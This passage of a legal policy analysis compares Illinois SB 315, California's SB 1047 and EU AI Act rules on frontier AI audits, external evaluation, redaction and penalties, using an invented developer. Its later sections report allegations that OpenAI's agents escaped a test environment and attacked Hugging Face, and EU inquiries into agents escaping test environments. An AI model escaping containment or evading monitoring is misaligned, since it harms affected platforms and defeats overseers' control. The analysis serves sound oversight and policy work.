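A developer that wants to use this route declares its intention to the agency. The state then treats it as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Failing to meet the federal standard violates the Illinois Act, so the developer remains under the state's supervision. The developer can later withdraw the declaration and go back to complying with the Illinois rules directly.

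The audit condition was added late, in the text of 19 May, which also let a federal standard replace the whole Act. The draft of 11 May had let a federal standard replace only the section on incident reporting, so it did not need an audit condition. Without the condition, a federal law that covered little more than incident reporting could have released developers from the audit.

A qualifying federal audit must cover incident reporting, but the Illinois audit does not, because it covers Section 10 and the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. A federal law that copied the Illinois audit clause word for word might therefore fail the Illinois test for equivalence. The agency could avoid this result by reading "substantially equivalent" broadly.

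Latham & Watkins notes that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Because the review is voluntary, it would not meet the audit condition, which applies only where the federal text requires audits. The firm suggests that a later federal framework could qualify if it covered audits, incident reports and risk assessments.

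### Votes, supporters and objections

The legislature passed the bill 16 days after the first draft of the audit clause. According to *IL SB0315* (2026), a record from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, SB 315 had existed since January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech", but Edly-Allen's amendment of 11 May 2026 replaced its entire contents. The Senate adopted four amendments on 21 May and passed the bill the same day by 52 votes to 5. The House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May. Curran became a co-sponsor.

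OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. OpenAI preferred federal rules but wanted aligned state laws that could serve as a national standard. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team told a Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could lead in creating that standard, NPR Illinois reports. She testified before Edly-Allen filed the audit text, so her testimony shows support for matching state laws more than for audits. After the House vote, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, welcomed "enforceable accountability" and hoped that other states and the federal government would build on the law.

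Shaw Local reports that the May amendments to the bill drew on recommendations and requests from Anthropic, the state emergency agency, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. The amendments delayed the audit by a year and allowed developers to restrict how auditors handle documents, but they also added the competence and financial-interest rules. It is unclear from press reports who asked for which change, so it would be unfair to assume that Anthropic wanted only the changes that made its audit easier.

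Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. That objection is weak, because a startup with less than $500 million in revenue does not need an audit unless its affiliates' revenue brings the total above that amount. Kudon was more persuasive in warning that smaller companies that adapt existing models could count as frontier developers in the future, and that $500 million may not be much revenue in a fast-growing industry. The uncertainty about modified models supports the first warning, and the revenue threshold does not rise automatically as the industry grows.

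He also complained that Illinois had broken an understanding that three states would adopt the same framework. The audit requirement does depart from that framework. NPR Illinois reports that New York required a single audit when a developer became large enough, but Latham & Watkins and Cooley both find no audit requirement in New York's law, so NPR Illinois may have been describing an earlier version. Still, the extra burden is smaller than the legal difference suggests, because an Illinois auditor can check the same risk management framework that the company publishes in California and New York.

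The amendments did least to answer an objection from TechNet, a technology trade group. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on 20 May that Illinois would make private actors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. She exaggerated how subjective much of the work is. For example, whether Larkfield finished two tests before a release is a question of fact. But she was right that the standards are missing, and auditors need much more judgment to decide whether a statement is misleading or a manager has enough authority.

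Some supporters thought the audit requirement was too weak. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, told NPR Illinois that a developer could follow its framework exactly and still release something risky. He wanted outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves and judge when models were ready for release.

### A worked calendar

Suppose Larkfield trained its first frontier model in 2027 and had revenue of $420 million that year. In 2028, its revenue passed $500 million in October and totaled $610 million for the year. Larkfield would become a large frontier developer in 2029 rather than 2028, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year.

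| Date | What the Act requires of Larkfield |
| --- | --- |
| October 2028 | No new duties yet |
| 1 January 2029 | A published framework, a filed disclosure statement with the fee paid, and an anonymous channel for staff concerns |
| End of March 2029 | A first summary for the state of any assessments of risk from internal use, unless Larkfield has set another reasonable schedule |
| 1 April 2029 | The 90 days have passed and the audit duty begins |
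| 2030 | A second audit, if revenue in 2029 also exceeded $500 million |

The 90 days apply only to the audit, so Larkfield has no grace period for the framework. It should start writing the framework when its sales forecasts first suggest that it will cross the threshold. Larkfield could have even less time if a company with $2 billion in annual revenue bought it in June 2028. The buyer's 2027 revenue would count, so Larkfield could become a large developer on the day of the purchase.

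The Act requires Larkfield to "annually retain" an auditor beginning on 1 April 2029. This could mean that Larkfield must have hired one by that date, or that it has a year from that date to do so. Signing a contract by 1 April is the cautious choice, because missing an audit can lead to a civil penalty and Larkfield would gain little by waiting.

The Act does not specify what period the audit must examine. Larkfield's duties as a large developer began on 1 January 2029, so the most natural period is calendar 2029, with a report early in 2030. Larkfield could instead ask the auditor to examine only January to March and report in May. If it then released a new model in September, no auditor would examine that release until the second audit. The auditor might also need to look at 2028, because parts of Section 10 already applied to Larkfield as a smaller developer, such as the basic transparency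 report and the ban on misleading statements about risk.

By the time the auditor arrives, Larkfield will need dated records of its capability assessments, safeguard tests and release decisions, along with its summaries of internal-use risk. It will also need to show who is responsible for following the framework and whether that person can delay a launch. Latham & Watkins suggests appointing a chief AI safety officer, giving the board or a board committee oversight of catastrophic risk, and writing down how staff should escalate incidents. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the first compulsory one. Larkfield could run one in the autumn of 2028, which would leave a few months to fix any problems it found.

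The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Larkfield must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but if the auditor takes 14 months, the public and the state have to wait at least that long.

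## Who sees the audit report, and what happens when a developer fails?

Under both SB 1047 and the Illinois Act, the developer publishes a redacted copy of its audit report. The main difference is that California's Attorney General could have read the full report on request, while Illinois officials have no such right under the Act.

### Who gets which version

The table compares the California Legislature's SB 1047, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with the Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed. Under both, the developer keeps the full report and decides what to remove before publishing the rest.

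| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full report | Developer; Attorney General on request | Developer |
| Redacted report | Public and Attorney General | Public, Attorney General and state emergency agency |
| Separate summary | None | High-level summary for the public |
| Deadline for publishing | None | 30 days after the developer receives the report |
| Grounds for redaction | Public safety; trade secrets; information that state and federal law makes confidential | Trade secrets; the developer's cybersecurity; public safety; national security; compliance with federal or state law |
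| Explanation of redactions | No duty | Their character and justification, as far as secrecy allows |
| How long the developer keeps the full report | While the model is in commercial or public use, plus five years | While a frontier model is deployed, plus five years |
| Other records it must keep | Safety test records, for the same period | Redacted information, for five years |
| Exempt from public-records law | Audit reports disclosed to the Attorney General | Unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that reach the state |

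The Illinois Act lets the agency and the Attorney General ask for the report, but only "with redactions". This power adds very little because, as Levi and colleagues also note, the developer must already send them a redacted copy. Yet the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters must have expected officials to hold some. A developer could provide one voluntarily, or the Attorney General could obtain one in a lawsuit.

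The similar retention periods in SB 1047 and the Illinois text may work differently, because SB 1047 tied the period to "the covered model", whereas Illinois ties it to "a frontier model". If Larkfield, the invented developer, always has at least one frontier model on the market, the Illinois wording could require it to keep every audit report indefinitely. California's AB 1405 has a ten-year retention rule.

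### Does publication make audits less candid or less secure?

Publishing an audit report may discourage people from speaking frankly. A manager who expects to read her words on the company's website may tell the auditor less, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired may write more blandly. Redaction doesn't solve this, because neither text lets a company redact a passage just because it is embarrassing. If a safety manager told Larkfield's auditor that executives had pressed her to rush a test, Larkfield would normally have to publish the remark if it appeared in the report, so the company would have a reason to keep it out.

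However, much of an audit doesn't depend on frank conversation. The developer must hand over the materials the auditor needs, and making the report public doesn't change the dates in test logs. Secrecy can also make auditors less honest. If only the developer read the report, the auditor could soften a finding without any outsider noticing.

Publishing documented facts is therefore easy to defend, but publishing opinions about a company's culture is harder. Auditors could give those opinions to a regulator in a separate confidential report, but neither text provides for one. EU law already requires large online platforms to publish audit reports, and a later section covers how informative those reports are.

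The security objection is that a report on Larkfield's filter might quote the wording that got past it in 12 of 400 attempts, which would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. Both texts let the developer remove such details, but it might remove too much. If Larkfield explained a redaction as "sensitive details of safeguard testing", an Illinois official who had only the redacted copy could not tell whether Larkfield had removed one dangerous prompt or an entire adverse finding.

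SB 1047 addressed excessive redaction by letting the Attorney General compare the redacted report with the full one. But a state office that holds the full report could leak it or be hacked, and an exemption from public-records law only blocks records requests. Officials could instead read the report at the developer's offices without taking a copy. Illinois already lets developers impose the same condition on auditors. This would be a modest change to the Act, and it would make excessive redaction much riskier for the developer.

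### One skipped test under both laws

Suppose Larkfield's framework still requires two safeguard tests before each release. In September 2029, Larkfield runs one, skips the other and releases the model. Its auditor discovers this and delivers the report on 1 March 2030.

**Is the finding itself a violation?** In Illinois, Larkfield broke the law in September 2029 by failing to comply with its own framework, and the auditor's finding is only evidence of that violation. The Attorney General would still have to prove the violation in court, where Larkfield could dispute it. SB 1047 would have led to much the same result, because it required a developer to ensure that its protocol was "implemented as written". Under that bill, a court could also have counted the skipped test against Larkfield when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

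A favourable overall conclusion from the auditor would not protect Larkfield from a penalty in Illinois. The auditor could decide that Larkfield "substantially complied" with its duties for the year and list the skipped test as a material deviation. But the penalty clause applies to any failure to comply with the framework and does not contain the word "substantially", so the Attorney General could still seek a penalty for the skipped test.

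Neither text requires the auditor to tell the state what it found. In Illinois, Larkfield has until 31 March 2030 to publish the summary and the redacted report, and to send the redacted report to the state. The redacted report should still show that a test never took place, because that is hard to describe as a trade secret or a security risk. If Larkfield publishes nothing by the deadline, it commits another violation.

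The Illinois auditor might not even be free to warn the state earlier. The developer can bind the auditor to confidentiality, and the Act's whistleblower protections seem to be written for the developer's own employees. SB 1047 defined "employee" to include contractors who assess the risk of critical harm, which might have protected members of the audit team who went to the Attorney General.

**Must Larkfield fix the problem?** The Illinois auditor must include any recommendations for improvement, but Larkfield does not have to accept them. Neither text sets a deadline for fixing the problem. Running the missing test in April 2030 would be sensible, but it would not undo the breach. If Larkfield skips the test again for its next model, the next auditor should report it, and the maximum penalty will be higher.

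Larkfield could also drop the rule. In Illinois, it could amend its framework to require only one test, publish the change with a justification, and legally release its next model after that test. The public could see and criticise the change. Dropping the rule would have been riskier under SB 1047, because the protocol had to specify protections that would meet the duty of reasonable care.

By the time the Illinois report becomes public, customers will have been using the model for about six months. The auditor has no power to withdraw it under either the Illinois Act or SB 1047. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, which might have taken the model off the market or blocked the next one. The Illinois Act provides for financial penalties but not injunctions, although it preserves remedies under other laws.

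The disclosure statement is the nearest thing Illinois has to a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. But it covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so a bad audit does not affect the statement.

### The penalties

The Illinois Act allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. It applies to large developers that:

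- have no independent audit
- fail to publish or send a required document
- make a prohibited misleading statement
- fail to report a critical safety incident
- break their own framework

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The state emergency agency can separately charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, after notice and a hearing.

SB 1047 would also have left enforcement of the audit duty to the Attorney General, but its maximum penalties would have risen with the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for a later one. A developer that spent $100 million on computing power to train a model could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation.

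However, those penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. If Larkfield's skipped test had harmed nobody, the Attorney General would have had to argue that releasing the model without the test was itself a threat. Illinois has a much lower maximum penalty but requires no proof of harm or danger, so its law is better suited to punishing the kind of breach an audit is likely to find.

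SB 1047 also had penalties for auditors who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly. These were apparently up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The drafting was poor, though a court could probably have worked out what the legislature meant. One reference pointed to the developer's duty to publish the report when it was probably meant to point to the ban on knowing misrepresentation, and the $50,000 limit referred only to a section on operators of computing clusters. The Illinois Act has no penalties for auditors, so any claim against a careless auditor would depend on ordinary civil liability.

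### Would $3 million deter anyone?

A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. The industry's leaders are much larger, so the table also shows a developer with an illustrative $50 billion in annual revenue.

| | $500 million in revenue | $50 billion in revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million penalty as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| $3 million penalty as a share of revenue | 0.6% | 0.006% |
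| Time needed to take in $3 million | About 2 days | About 32 minutes |
| Extra revenue from releasing a week early, if the model raises sales by 10% | About $1 million | About $96 million |

The last row is the most relevant to a company tempted to skip a test. Suppose the test would delay a release by a week, and the company sees a 50% chance that the state will discover the breach, sue and win the maximum penalty. The expected penalty for a first violation is then $500,000. The smaller developer would gain about $1 million in revenue, but much less in profit, so the penalty might influence its decision. The larger developer's extra revenue would be almost 200 times the expected penalty, and even a certain $3 million penalty would take only about 3% of it.

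Penalties for separate violations can add up. If Larkfield skipped a test, claimed on its website that it had followed its framework and then failed to publish the audit report, it might face three penalties totalling $7 million. That is 1.4% of revenue for the smaller company but 0.014% for the larger one. The Act does not define how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether ten releases without a test are one violation or ten.

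Penalties that rise with the company's revenue or the model's cost avoid much of this problem. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue and a $1 billion model, SB 1047's maximum penalties would have been 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue, the same percentages as Illinois's maximums for a developer at the state's threshold. Fines under the EU's AI Act can also rise with a company's revenue.

Publishing an adverse finding could easily cost the largest developers more than the fine, because customers might delay contracts and insurers might raise their prices. The Illinois Act gives private individuals no right to sue over a violation, but it leaves other laws intact, so a person injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and try to use the audit report as evidence. Because so much of the deterrent comes from publication, weak checks on redaction undermine the Act more than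 they would if its fines were large.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Even without an audit law, California has already sued a frontier developer over its safety practices. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. The complaint alleges that in July the agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

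CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and of violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Press accounts do not name SB 53 as a basis, and the suit does not appear to rely directly on any frontier AI statute. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices allows the state to rely on breaches of other statutes.

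These general laws give Bonta remedies that the Illinois Act lacks. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, less than the Illinois maximum for one first violation. If it counted each user who saw a misleading statement as a violation, the total could be far higher.

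The suit also shows how hard it can be for a state to find out what happened. Bonta's office announced an investigation and served a subpoena in September (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), though IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

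Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of the attack. Myrow notes that this depends on the case not settling before trial. A full audit report could give an attorney general some of that evidence before an incident, but a heavily redacted one might leave an attorney general in the same position Bonta says he is in now.

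It is uncertain whether an Illinois-style audit would have caught the problem. The Hugging Face attack might not have counted as a critical safety incident, because the definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The auditor would have had better grounds to examine OpenAI's testing rules, since the framework must cover the risk of models getting around oversight during internal use. According to CBS News, Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. An auditor could have checked such assurances against the monitoring logs, at least if the assurances concerned how OpenAI managed catastrophic risk.

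Enforcement also depends on the Attorney General having enough technical staff. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The Illinois Attorney General will need similar expertise to judge whether an adverse finding is worth taking to court, and no other office can bring the case if the Attorney General declines.

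OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims, but he has a point that lawsuits can single out one company, since they tend to follow incidents that become public. An annual audit would apply to every large developer, including those whose failures nobody outside the company has noticed.

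## What must outsiders check under European Union AI law?

Under European Union law, outsiders test the most capable AI models, but nobody outside the company has to audit how it manages risk. Even the outside testing rests largely on a voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading developers have signed. For everything else, the EU relies on the companies themselves and on the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. (A provider is a company that puts a model on the EU market.)

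### The duties in the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of models with systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises its four duties:

- test the model to find out which systemic risks it poses
- judge how serious those risks are and reduce them
- keep a record of serious incidents and notify the authorities
- keep the model secure, both physically and against cyberattacks

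These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Act has no equivalent of the outside audits that another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires of large online platforms.

As CSET summarizes them, none of the four duties mentions an outsider, but the Commission treats outside testing as part of the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November 2026 that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have external experts test them, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), from the Portuguese news site ECO. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose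 AI models* (2026) derives the role of external evaluators from the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and adds that the code of practice spells out that role. A company that has not signed the code could still argue that its own staff can assess the risks well enough, though it is hard to predict whether that argument would succeed.

### A voluntary code with legal weight

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts, on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out one way to meet the Article 55 duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, where member states have seats, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies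 that prove compliance in other ways.

CSET overstates this benefit by calling it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in the final text of the chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory that followed the Code had broken the law, although it would probably hesitate to punish a company for practices that the Commission had endorsed.

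The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Soares reports that Meta had not signed as of July 2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with Article 55, and CSET expects the Code to indicate how much rigour regulators will want from them.

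Many of the 21 signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the number of signatures overstates the chapter's reach. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add other criteria or make it easier for companies to contest their status.

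### Outside evaluation of the model

Appendix 3.5 contains the chapter's main requirement for outside scrutiny. Before releasing a model, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test it for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. Every signatory must consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The tests must also cover how well the safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them.

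Samwald and colleagues define "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaching conclusions free from its control. As written, this is stricter than the Illinois ban on financial interests. A firm that earned most of its income from one developer would probably be financially dependent on it, even if the firm owned no shares in the developer. But the definition doesn't specify how much income from one client would make a firm dependent.

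Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, and proper information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. The chapter suggests that members of a qualified team might have a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, have designed a widely used test, or have worked in the field for three years.

The chapter is more specific about access than the Illinois Act, whose access right covers only "materials". Where appropriate, evaluators should receive:

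- the model's chains of thought, which are the reasoning it writes out before answering, and technical data such as its internal activations
- the version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals do not hide dangerous abilities
- the model's specifications, relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough computing power, engineering support and time, with 20 business days given as an example that suits most risks and methods

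Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, gave its hired specialists about half that time, two weeks. They found that 12 of 400 attacks got past its filter. Under the Code, Larkfield would have had to include that result in the Safety and Security Model Report, which a company sends to the AI Office for each model, and explain there why the remaining risk was acceptable. It could not have released the model without first determining that the risk was acceptable. An Illinois auditor would not have to consider that question.

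Larkfield would still choose its own evaluators, set its own criteria for acceptable risk and make the final decision, but it would have to explain its choice of evaluators to the AI Office, provide any available reports from them, and describe how their findings influenced the release. It would also have to describe the access it gave the evaluators, or have them describe it to the AI Office directly. Illinois gives auditors no comparable way to report directly to the state.

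Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not sue or cut off evaluators who follow basic rules on matters such as user data, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These rules are close to the open testing that the California Report favoured, and they protect testers more than a contract that lets the company decide what they may publish.

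### The two exemptions

A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose Larkfield releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already assessed. It must show that the new version:

- creates no materially different scenario for harm
- scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk
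- has no other known difference that could materially raise the risk

The exemption applies to one risk at a time, so the small version might need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. For any risk it covers, the exemption also means Larkfield doesn't have to give outsiders access after release.

Some exemption makes sense, because repeating an expensive evaluation for a weaker copy of a tested model would waste scarce expertise, but this one has two weak points. First, a model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as a reference even if no outsider evaluated it, as long as the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Second, once a similarly safe model has gone through the company's own full risk assessment, it can become the reference for the next one, so small increases from one model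 to the next could add up to a large one without an outside test. However, the AI Office receives the company's justification each time and could object, and a new flagship model that clearly outperforms its predecessors would not qualify for the exemption.

The other exemption applies when a company fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still has no evaluator, it may rely on its internal tests, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter does not require the company to postpone the release.

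Without this exemption, a shortage of evaluators could keep a safe model off the market. But a company that wanted to avoid outside evaluation could offer a low fee or awkward dates, then report that no qualified evaluator had accepted. The AI Office would have to judge from the Model Report whether the company had really tried to find one. Asking the evaluators who declined would make this easier.

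### Who checks the company?

The chapter has three provisions on checking the company's security and management, and none of them always requires an outsider.

**Security.** Signatories must confirm that their protections against theft and sabotage work. They need regular independent external security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which each company initially judges for itself. This suits a large developer with a strong security team, but a company with a weak team may not recognize that its expertise is inadequate.

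A signatory must assess its framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if a serious incident casts doubt on its safeguards. It must consider whether the framework is appropriate for the risks over the next year and whether the company has followed it. The assessment covers both adequacy and compliance, so it is broader than the Illinois audit, but the company can carry out all of it itself. If Larkfield skipped one of its two safeguard tests, its own staff would have to record the breach and the reasons for it, and make a plan if it might happen again.

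**Assurance to the board.** Someone must advise a company's board, or another suitable independent body, on whether the company's risk management is adequate. The chapter calls for internal assurance "and, as appropriate, external assurance", and mentions third-party auditors as one possible source. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so the AI Office could argue that a particular company needs an outside auditor, perhaps because its internal auditors had missed a serious failure. The company could plausibly reply that, elsewhere in the same measure, the chapter gives external auditors a role only "if available".

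| Provision | Is an outsider required? | What the check covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation before release | Yes, with two exemptions | The model and its safeguards |
| Access for evaluators after release | Yes, except for similarly safe models | The model and its safeguards |
| Security review | Only if internal expertise is inadequate | Protection of weights and infrastructure |
| Framework assessment | No | Risk governance |
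| Assurance to the board | Only "as appropriate" | Risk governance |

The security review covers part of risk governance, because it can include matters such as which employees have access to the weights. The evaluations before and after release do not cover risk governance. An evaluator may learn much about a company from how it handles requests for access, but has no mandate to read board minutes or check who approved a launch.

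The AI Office sees much more of a company's paperwork than Illinois officials will. Signatories must give the office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. They must also provide the Model Report by the time of release, with redactions only where national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The chapter does not explicitly require companies to send their framework assessments, so the AI Office may have to ask for those.

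The public gets less information, because signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET criticises this provision for severely limiting outside scrutiny. A researcher who doubts Larkfield's account may have nothing to compare it with, whereas Illinois requires at least a redacted audit report.

### From the third draft to the final text

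The third draft of the Code came out on 11 March 2025, four months before the final version. It contained 16 commitments on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), while the final chapter has ten. Some commitments were merged, so the lower number does not prove that the Code was weakened. For example, the draft's commitment to assess risks throughout a model's life became part of the final commitment on frameworks.

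*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) had the same basic sequence as the final text. A company would adopt a framework, identify and analyse its systemic risks, and decide whether they were acceptable. The draft also included the warning that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The third draft contained no key performance indicators, and its drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version. They tightened the reporting commitments instead. Indicators might have given an outside checker fixed measures to apply. The final text relies heavily on words like "appropriate", "adequate" and "state-of-the-art", which can still apply as the technology changes but leave more room for argument. If Larkfield's evaluators complained that it had given them too little computing power, they would have to persuade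 the AI Office that the amount was inadequate, because the Code sets no figure.

The final text may also have loosened the comparison between old and new models. Oliver and colleagues referred to "safe originator models", which suggests models from which the company derived the new one. The final text's "safe reference model" can be any model the company understands well enough, including one from another developer.

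The draft had an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and updating the Code. The final chapter has no such appendix, but its chairs asked in a separate statement for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. Regular updates matter for outside evaluation because a method that counts as state of the art in 2025 could be obsolete by 2027.

### The AI Office's own powers

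Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties through the AI Office. The Commission would normally start with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information needed, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

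If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. A scientific panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, which can lead to an evaluation. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* (2026).

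The Commission can then order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation. The fines are for breaches of the Act, so a company that departs from the Code is not necessarily liable to one.

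The two limits are equal at €500 million in turnover. Smaller companies face the €15 million maximum, which could be a large share of their income. For the previous section's developer with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam nevertheless expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, Help Net Security reports in *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine.

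These powers partly make up for the lack of a mandatory governance audit, because the AI Office can demand the records an auditor would want. Signatories must record their key risk decisions and be ready to show them to the AI Office on request. But Mondaq describes the powers to interview people and inspect premises as applying to AI systems, such as a chatbot built by the same company as the underlying model. For the model itself, it mentions only documents and evaluations. Larkfield's logs might show that a safety test never took place, but the AI Office might need to interview staff to find out why.

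Insiders can help fill that gap. Help Net Security reports that the AI Office has opened an anonymous reporting channel for people with a professional connection to a provider, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff. The Code's chairs had asked for a dedicated channel a year earlier. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also file complaints about the model's provider.

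The chairs' other main concern was staffing. They wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, recruit much faster, and pay technical experts more. The Commission receives every framework and Model Report, so it needs people who can judge them.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

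Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. But Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received safety questions and about 20 received copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* (2026), so the figure of 30 most likely covers both groups. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

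Euractiv reports that, among its safety questions, the Commission asked developers how much access they gave external evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outside, how they monitored models after release, and how they protected them from theft. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had enclosed guidance on how companies should conduct external evaluations, because advanced models had become so hard to assess. A company that gave its evaluators little time or access will now find it harder to claim it did not know what the regulator expected.

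Mätzler notes that each letter was titled "Simple request for information". The companies are still legally required to answer, according to Euractiv. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the company then risks a fine.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments, asking how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe, ECO reports. Under the Code, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, better reporting rules would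 not be enough, and someone would also have to check whether the companies' monitoring works.

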